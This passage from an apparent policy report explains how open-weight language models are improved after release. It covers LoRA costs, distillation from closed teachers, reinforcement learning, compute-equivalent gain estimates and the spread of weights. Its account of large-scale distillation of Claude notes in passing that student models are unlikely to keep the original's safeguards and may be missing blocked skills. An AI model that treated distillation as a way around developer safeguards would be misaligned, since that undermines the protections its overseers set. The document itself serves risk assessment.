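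If the same 0.4 percent applies across the 70-billion-parameter model, only about 270 million parameters need gradients and running averages. These parameters, with their gradients and averages, take up a little over 4 gigabytes, and the frozen weights take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. The total is about 145 gigabytes instead of 1,120. Compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits each shrinks them to 35 gigabytes, which fits on a single large chip. The finished correction, called an adapter, is a file of about half a gigabyte. A user can store many adapters for one base model, send them to others easily, or add one permanently to the weights so the model runs no slower than before.

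LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Ordinary training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 to run the model forward, 2 to pass the error signal back through its layers, and 2 to calculate gradients for the weights. LoRA avoids most of the last part, so it still needs about two-thirds of the computation. The whole base model also has to be in memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Even at 4 bits each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, which requires eighteen 80-gigabyte chips. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation but not the memory. Fine-tuning such a model with LoRA therefore takes at least as much hardware as running it.

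### Distilled reasoning

Good worked examples are expensive if people have to write them. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model writes them instead. A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards answers that are wrong or badly written, and fine-tunes the "student" model on the rest. If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token, but a closed teacher usually provides only the text.

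Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how little data further training can require. They collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on those questions with reasoning and answers generated by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours. Before training, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 15, or 17 when the scaffold also made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. On MATH500, a larger and easier set, its score rose from 84 to 93 percent.

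Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours, and the resulting model solved only one more AIME problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000 did without the extra reasoning. On a test of 30 problems, a difference of one means little, but the other 58,000 examples clearly added much less than the selected 1,000. The low cost excludes the work of collecting and filtering the questions, and the much larger cost of developing the teacher model.

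### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning can train a model on tasks without worked solutions, as long as a program can check the results. The model attempts each task several times, and the checker scores each attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) lists GRPO as one of the two usual algorithms. In GRPO, the training program compares each score with the average for all attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. The program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. As in supervised fine-tuning, the result can be a full set of new weights or a LoRA adapter.

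When all eight attempts at a task fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the task. It also learns nothing from tasks it always solves. If the model succeeds only 1 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of groups of eight attempts will include a success. This fits a result in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which trained three models on problems of different difficulty with the same number of attempts. All three had the best average results on five mathematics benchmarks when trained on problems of medium difficulty.

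For agent tasks, the model works in a scaffold and receives a score at the end of a run. In July 2025 the research project Agentica and the company Together AI released DeepSWE, which they made by training the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software tasks. The agent explored and edited a project's code, and received a reward only if its changes passed the tests. After six days of training on 64 H100 chips, the model solved about 42 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, up from about 23 percent. This gain of about 19 points is much larger than the 6-point difference that can appear between identical runs on the benchmark.

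At $2 per GPU-hour, the DeepSWE run would cost about $18,000, compared with $14 for the training in *s1*. Reinforcement learning is more expensive mainly because the model has to generate all of its own attempts, and each attempt yields only a single score. For an agent, one attempt can involve dozens of steps. A developer can waste fewer attempts by distilling first, as the developers of the olympiad mathematics model did, so that the model succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

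### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or brings out abilities that it acquired in pre-training. The newsletter Interconnects defends the second view in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. It compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps all season while making the car much faster through other changes. For example, the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small model from Ai2, rose from 35 to 48 on a set of tests after the team improved its post-training and left pre-training mostly unchanged. The article also notes that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can produce better results than supervised training on as many as 14.3 million examples. A few thousand problems seem too few to teach mathematics from scratch, so the model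 probably knew much of it already. But this evidence is indirect, because it does not show what the base model could do.

Giving the models repeated attempts is a more direct test, as it was for scaffolds. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) summarizes results from Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that the base model solves more problems than the trained one when each gets hundreds of attempts. The base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

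*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar small experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. When the base model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it solved these problems 23.5 percent of the time on average, and it solved every one within 64 attempts. The paper also found that about 86 percent of the strengthening of the model's internal features took place in the first 50 training steps. Formatting changed first, and improvements connected with reasoning built up more slowly.

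School problems are a weak test of new abilities because a model trained for mathematics should be able to solve them. Allowing hundreds of attempts can also make a base model look better than it is, because a test that checks only the final answer counts a flawed argument as a success if it ends in the right number.

*What Outcome RL Buys* points out that because every test limits how many tokens a model may write, a model can score better after training just by finishing in time. The paper therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. By this measure, as its subtitle indicates, reinforcement learning mainly helps models finish and makes them more reliable, and only rarely extends what they can solve. Eight wrong answers are weak evidence that the base model lacked an ability, since a model that succeeds 5 percent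 of the time would fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Some of the gains counted as new knowledge will therefore be abilities the base model already had, so the finding that such gains are rare is more convincing.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers evidence on the other side, arguing that reinforcement learning can improve a model's performance on simple subtasks until it can combine them into solutions that the base model would not produce. This might happen because errors compound across steps. If a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem about 12 percent of the time. Each step was well within the base model's ability, but no practical number of attempts would have revealed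 that it could solve the whole problem.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* looks for new abilities inside the model by identifying features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity, and scoring how closely each is connected with reasoning. Thirteen features had scores close to zero at the first few checkpoints of reinforcement learning and clearly positive scores by the end. The paper takes this as direct evidence that training builds new reasoning behavior. The result does show that training did more than strengthen existing features, but the base model may still have been able to solve the same problems in some other way.

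Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every token some probability above zero, so strictly speaking, a base model could produce any solution. The answer therefore depends on how rare success must be before researchers treat an ability as absent. The two sides also tend to study different amounts of training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that short training mostly brings out existing abilities, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning if the model has room to improve.

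Distillation more clearly expands what a model can do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found such an expansion when a model learned from a stronger teacher, but not when it was trained with reinforcement learning. This makes sense because reinforcement learning works with solutions the model produces itself, while a teacher can show it solutions it would almost never produce.

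How to predict how capable a released model could become depends on whether further training only brings out existing abilities or also creates new ones. If it only brings out existing abilities, a developer can estimate the model's limit before release by giving it many attempts at problems with checkable answers. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 attempts would have revealed all 29 later gains. If training creates abilities, the limit also depends on how long others train the model and on what tasks. The developer then has to do some training of its own to estimate the limit, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks before release. The evidence suggests that repeated attempts predict the effects of short reinforcement learning well. They give only a lower bound for long training on tasks with many steps, and especially for distillation, because a released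 model may later learn from teachers that do not exist yet.

### Closed models as teachers

Distillation gives open-weight models a source of capability besides their own pre-training. The teacher can be a closed model, as in *s1*, because the student needs only its answers. Reuters found similar cases in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Once a team has such a dataset, it can train any number of models on it without paying for the teacher again.

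Distillation is generally legal and very common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, and in 2026 governments began to dispute who was doing this.

In that post, published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the companies wanted skills in reasoning, coding and tool use. It said they collected answers for training and generated tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Anthropic also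 warned that models built this way were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that the three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post does not include the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. The number of exchanges also does not show how much they helped. *s1* used only 1,000 examples, so even 150,000 exchanges could matter a great deal, but only if a company chose them well and trained on them.

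In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, PBS News (2026) reported. In July, the week after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, he said the government had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. Moonshot had told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

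Public evidence about K3 is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found in a statistical analysis that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but such text is common on the internet, and the analysis cannot show how much of K3's ability came from it. Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source because so little time had passed between the releases of Fable and K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Other researchers objected that the government had presented no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

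In September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of similar campaigns in a joint advisory, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), its spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique and accuses the United States of double standards, since some American companies have disclosed that they distill Chinese models. The same month, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing nearly 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts, then training on the answers, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

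Both sides accept that distillation has legitimate uses. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes Kratsios as saying that it plays a vital role in open innovation when developers use it lawfully to make smaller models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by OpenAI and many others, asks policymakers to act against unlawful extraction from closed models without restricting distillation itself. The dispute is therefore mainly about unauthorized access and scale.

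It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to recent Chinese models. In the Reuters report, a US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason these models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work say it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot replace the base model, which still requires large-scale pre-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation would therefore mostly slow companies' updates between major releases, while limits on computing power would affect the next generation of base models.

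A student model also cannot learn from answers that the teacher's developer blocks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain K3's uneven results. K3 did well on general and programming benchmarks, but it scored 32.2 percent in a government test of advanced cyberattack skills, where the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent with their filters turned off. Anthropic's filters normally block requests for such skills, so a training set collected from Claude would contain few examples of them. The result fits the accusation, but it would look much the same if Moonshot had trained K3 on its own and put little effort into these skills.

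## How large the gains are

The improvements described so far are hard to compare. Reinforcement learning added 19 points on software bugs, for example, and an optimized scaffold added 25 on legal questions, but a point on one test can be much harder to gain than a point on another. The scores also do not show how an enhancement compares with the main alternative, training a better model from the start. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted published results into a common unit, the extra training compute needed for the same improvement.

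### Compute-equivalent gain

They call this unit the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

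compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40 percent on a test, and 55 percent with a new prompting method. If models of the same family need 5 × 10²³ FLOP to score 55 percent without that method, the gain is 5. The definition assumes that developers trained all of these models with the best balance of parameters and data. Otherwise, the models used more compute than their scores required.

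Published papers rarely contain the data for the third step, so Davidson and colleagues looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain.

Toolformer, which researchers at Meta presented in 2023, is a good example. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model with about 6 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. On tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and had no such tools. Davidson and colleagues put the training compute at 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-J and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3:

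gain > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20

The fine-tuning used 2,000 batches of 128 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 260 million tokens. This took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.1 percent of the compute used in GPT-J's original training. Training a model like GPT-3 instead would have taken about 30,000 times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

The gain was smaller on other tasks. In general question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with 7 times as much compute. In translation, it did not improve significantly even though it could use a translation system, so the gain there was a factor of 1.

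### The estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for all five kinds of technique in their survey. The table gives one example of each kind. A value of 1 in the last column means the technique does not raise the cost of running the model.

| Kind | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute (share of original training) | Inference compute (multiple of original) |
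|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | more than 20 on mathematics, facts and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompts | Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| Scaffolds | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | more than 10 on short programming problems | 0 | about 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that rates 100 candidates | more than 26 on school mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 |
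| Fine-tuning data | Orca, trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain from the techniques they surveyed at 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. The one-time cost never exceeded about 10 percent of the original training cost and was often below 0.1 percent. Techniques with larger gains tended to cost more, either up front or each time the model was used.

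Using 200 times the inference compute may be too expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day, but someone who needs a single good answer can easily afford it, since even 200 replies take a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

### Problems with the measure

Some of the highest estimates come from extrapolation. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several articles, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 and had used about ten times as much training compute. Davidson and colleagues assumed that every further 15 points would take another tenfold increase. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent, so its gain came to:

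10^(39/15) ≈ 400

Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because it rests on only two data points. The same method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a difficult mathematics test for Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific papers, when it also used majority voting. They consider some of the Minerva figures implausibly high. A direct comparison supports a gain of more than 67 from fine-tuning alone, because Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat a model with 540 billion parameters without the fine-tuning.

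The larger model in a comparison may also perform poorly for its compute, which makes the enhancement look more valuable. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting used Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with Anthropic models that were probably better trained, the gains on seven of eight benchmarks were only 1.2 to 2. Those benchmarks also contained less mathematics, where chain-of-thought prompting helps most, so better training explains only part of the drop.

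On the eighth benchmark, the prompting raised the largest model's score by more than 10 points, yet the formula gave a gain of 0.05, which would normally indicate serious harm. The formula failed because, without the prompting, the model with 175 billion parameters did worse than the one with 52 billion, so extra compute appeared to lower the score. More generally, a high gain can mean that an enhancement is powerful, or only that additional training barely helps on that test. For instance, language models learn arithmetic slowly from text, so even a simple calculator can improve a score as much as a huge amount of training compute would.

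For many agent tasks, C′ does not exist. For example, no amount of pre-training lets a model search the web without internet access. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for several scaffolds. The measure works worst for the tool-using agents whose abilities have grown most since 2023.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the benchmark. One technique, which let models look up similar passages in a database while predicting text, had a gain of 43 on a set of Wikipedia articles, between 8 and 17 on general web text, and close to 1 on two other tests. By contrast, a model trained with 20 times as much compute tends to improve at almost everything. Researchers also have a reason to publish the tests on which their method does best.

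Even on a single benchmark, the gain can depend on the number of attempts. Kim and colleagues' optimized scaffold put gpt-oss-20b ahead of gpt-oss-120b with one attempt per question, but not with 64. This implies that the gain was greater than the ratio of the two models' training compute with one attempt, but smaller with 64. A scaffold that mainly makes a model more reliable will have a high compute-equivalent gain in ordinary use, but a low one when users can try many times and check the results.

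Despite these problems, the survey is good evidence that a cheap addition can improve performance on a task that suits it as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. It is much weaker evidence that a model with a gain of 10 on one test is generally as capable as a model trained with ten times the compute.

### Later measurements

The research organization METR (2024), which tests AI agents, compared a developer's improvements with those of outsiders. It built agents from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and tested them on a varied set of moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's own post-training of GPT-4 raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then adjusted the prompts, improved the tools, and used more inference compute with the help of a trained reward model, but these changes had a smaller effect.

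This preliminary test covered only modest efforts, so it does not show the most that outsiders could achieve. It suggests that much of the easily available improvement comes from the developer's post-training. People who download a finished open-weight model already have that improvement, and any gains they make are on top of it.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the compute-equivalent gain to models that reason at length before answering. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of ordinary GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. On a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across OpenAI and Anthropic models and three benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about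 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute.

Epoch AI separated the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets users turn extended thinking on or off. It found that the two contributed about equally to this gain. Because their effects multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a little over threefold from each. Longer thinking also made the model more expensive to run, because it wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially its predecessor with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

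Reasoning helped on more kinds of tasks than most of the techniques in the 2023 survey did. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the benchmarks, including one in which the model must guess where a photograph was taken. On most of the others, scores rose by more than 5 points. But benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on such tasks, so the gain in everyday work may be smaller.

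Epoch AI had too little data to make the same estimate for Qwen or DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3 is also not a clean example of a model without reasoning training, because DeepSeek partly distilled it from an early version of R1, its reasoning model. The best later estimate therefore covers only closed models, and it measures a gain that developers made before release. Outsiders can add reasoning to a model that lacks it, as the *s1* experiment showed, but many current open-weight models are released with it, so users cannot obtain the tenfold gain a second time.

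Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* informally estimates how large a software project AI can complete when the results are easy to check. The estimate draws partly on the author's experience with a self-built scaffold and on a compiler written almost entirely by Claude. The author tentatively believed that, as of March 2026, publicly available models could complete half of such projects even when the work would take a person between a month and several years. This assumes a good scaffold and a budget similar to the cost of the human work. At high reliability, such as 90 percent, the author expected the feasible projects to be much shorter. The estimate combines the effects of the model, the scaffold and the spending, so the scaffold's contribution cannot be separated out. It also covers closed models, which the public can use but not download.

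### Combining and forecasting gains

Someone who enhances an open-weight model can use several techniques at once. If the gains multiplied, a 20-fold gain from tools and a 26-fold gain from a verifier would make a 520-fold gain together. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much smaller than the product, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes. They found few studies that measured techniques both separately and together.

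AlphaCode, a programming system that DeepMind presented in 2022, offers some evidence. DeepMind made six successive changes to a model with 1 billion parameters, which took the share of problems solved from 6.7 percent to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and finally 12.2 percent. The fourth and fifth changes accounted for most of the improvement. With all six changes, a model with 300 million parameters solved 7.5 percent, slightly more than the unchanged larger model, so the six changes together had a gain of about 6. Letting the small model generate a million candidate programs instead of a thousand increased the gain by a further factor of more than 100, but used 1,000 times the inference compute.

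In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly such gains accumulate. They did this for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, because any assessment of open or stolen weights has to consider what people will add later. They took the techniques from the 2023 survey, added others, and arranged them by date.

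Most of the next steps required judgment. They first reduced each gain to what they thought it would be on an "average task". For example, they put the gain from a web browser at 20 for answering questions, decided that this covered two-fifths of the average task, and wrote down 8. They then guessed how well each technique combined with earlier ones. This gave totals of 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompts, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Finally, they combined the five totals, from largest to smallest, with a formula that gives each one less weight than the one before:

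total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

M is a constant that stands for how well different kinds of enhancement combine. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 and called the choice arbitrary. The constant matters enormously, as putting their totals into the formula shows:

| Value of M | Combined gain |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200 |
| 0.6 | about 45,000 |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million |
| 1 (simple multiplication) | about 860 million |

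With M at 0.6, the combined gain had grown about tenfold per year. Values of M between 0.3 and 0.8, which Lifland and colleagues considered defensible, gave growth of 4-fold to 40-fold per year. They asked readers not to take the figure too seriously, and said the work was unfinished and involved much guesswork that was not always well justified.

Their data also weaken the 2023 estimate of a gain of more than 10 for LATS, which relies on GPT-3.5 with LATS beating GPT-4 without it on short programming problems. GPT-3.5 scored 86.9 percent with LATS, but four papers reported scores for GPT-4 ranging from 67 to 87 percent, so the result depends on which paper one uses. LATS's developers also confirmed to Lifland and colleagues that it used about 168 times the normal inference compute, rather than the 80 times the survey had assumed.

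However, LATS combined surprisingly well with ReAct, an earlier technique in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions. On HotpotQA, ReAct alone added about 9 points, LATS alone 39, and both together 49. This is a single case, but it shows that diminishing returns are not inevitable.

The forecast has a more basic problem for anyone assessing open weights, who needs to know how much one fixed model improves as new techniques appear. Researchers tested the published techniques on different models, usually with more inference compute as time went on, so some of the apparent trend may come from better models and the extra compute. Lifland and colleagues thought that other biases roughly cancelled this out, but they had no experiments to confirm it.

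They recommended running such experiments on the same base models with many combinations of enhancements. They also advised researchers to track scores directly, especially on tests related to dangerous abilities, because the compute-equivalent gain becomes hard to interpret over long periods. Controlled measurements are possible on a small scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested changes to the training process on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and compared the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. The article also distinguishes advances that depend on large amounts of compute from those that help models of every size. If enhancements differ in the same way, results from small models will not always carry over to large ones.

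### Which gains can be extrapolated

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discuss how well different gains can be forecast. Besides inference gain and systems gain, they describe asset gain, which comes from resources that the model's developer and testers lack, such as classified data, specialized hardware or expertise held by governments. They call all three "non-model gains" because the improvement does not come from a better base model. They expect other kinds of gain to become important later, for instance when robots use these models or when models keep learning after release.

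They consider inference gain the easiest to forecast. A tester can measure a model's score at several levels of spending, fit a curve, and extend it to a larger budget. Researchers have begun to find scaling laws for this. METR (2026) uses such a curve to define an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which humans and AI make the same progress on a task. The calculation requires the agent's scores at different budgets and an estimate of how much extra progress more human labor would produce, but not an estimate of training compute, so it avoids some of the problems with the compute-equivalent gain.

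Extending a curve can still produce a forecast that is too high. In the earlier example, the model has a 40 percent chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of the set and never solves the rest. It solves 20 percent of the set with one attempt, 32 percent with two and about 44 percent with four. The score rises by about 12 points with each doubling, so a straight line predicts about 67 percent for 16 attempts. The true figure is 50 percent, the most the model can reach with any number of attempts. Forecasts can also be too low, because a better way to use the same computation, such as recursive self-aggregation, can raise scores above the old curve.

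Systems gain is harder to extrapolate because it depends on what people invent. Goemans and colleagues think most systems built on leading models add little to the highest available capability, but some add a great deal. Their main example is Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent based on a language model to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Researchers can measure what existing scaffolds add to a model, but they can't predict from those measurements when someone will find a much better scaffold.

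Asset gain is the hardest to predict because even its present size is unknown. Goemans and colleagues, citing the 2023 survey, note that specialized data can bring improvements equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. The figure probably refers to Minerva. If so, it is one of the extrapolated estimates that the survey treats with caution, and the data were scientific papers, not government secrets. It supports the idea that good data can greatly improve performance in a narrow field, but it does not show what classified data would add. Few actors have such assets, but those that do can combine them with downloaded weights on their own machines, where no outside tester would see the result.

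### The base model as a constraint

Goemans and colleagues discuss an important objection to their argument. Scaffolds and extra computation can only bring out what the base model makes possible, and many of the most impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used leading or near-leading models. On this view, the few companies that train the best models still determine what AI can do, and enhancements hardly change the risk.

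Several results support the first part of the objection. Kim and colleagues' optimized scaffolds solved few questions that had been out of reach before, and in Liu and Han's tests the choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of scaffold. As an extreme example, Lifland and colleagues argue that practically no enhancement could make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

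But they also expect that a future GPT-6 without internet access would struggle to beat GPT-4 with internet access on tasks that involve acting online. A better base model cannot make up for the missing tool on these tasks, so the limit depends on the task as well as the model.

Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models and methods improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the leading companies keep the highest level. They point out that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They accept that controls on base models remain useful and argue only that other measures should accompany them.

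This reply is convincing about which limit matters, because a person who wants to do something harmful needs only a model that is good enough for the task, even if a better one exists elsewhere. The objection would be reassuring only if dangerous tasks always required the best models. But the examples do not show how much enhancements improve models at such tasks. Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught up with stronger models on benchmarks, many of which have easily checked answers. A long project in a laboratory or an unfamiliar computer network provides less feedback, so extra attempts may help less.

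Progress in base models also raises capability, perhaps more than enhancements do. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about 60-fold each year. This is a high estimate that relies partly on subjective weights. If it were right, one year of progress in training would produce a larger gain than most of the enhancements in the 2023 survey. People who want a more capable open-weight model may then gain more by downloading a newer one than by improving an old one, and they can often reuse their scaffolds and training data.

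## How capabilities spread once weights are public

After a developer publishes a model, its weights and the methods for improving it spread separately. Weights are large files, and people need suitable hardware to run them. A method may be just a paper and some code, and it often works with weights people downloaded long before it was published. The capability available to the public therefore rises when a better open-weight model comes out or when someone finds a better way to use an existing one.

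### Copies and derivatives

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. According to Hugging Face (2026), the 200 most popular models account for 49.6 percent of all downloads, while about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models, though published totals differ. In August, Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months. But *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from China's trade promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its site in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

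People also publish derivatives, which are fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise altered versions of an existing model. Hugging Face counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Some of the difference may come from other platforms, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope. Hugging Face, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, says 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared on its site every day in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 38,000 to 45,000 in total. That is at least a quarter of all the Qwen derivatives on the site. Not every derivative is an improvement, though. For example, the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning.

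Download counts are a poor guide to how many people have access to the strongest models. They miss private copies and hosted use, and one user can download the same model many times. Small and old models also make up much of the total. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report that Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters had more than 750 million downloads in 2025, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, had more than 500 million. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. A month after release, it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss at the same age. Smaller models are good enough for most uses and much easier to run, but someone who wants the most capable model needs only one copy of it.

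### Hardware and hosting

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all its weights in memory:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. Quantization shrinks the file by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values, which can be stored in 8 or 4 bits. The table gives the memory this formula implies, in gigabytes. Running the model takes somewhat more memory, especially with long texts.

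| Size of model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 140 | 70 | 35 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 | 2,800 | 1,400 |

A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 in competition mathematics by combining many of its own solutions.

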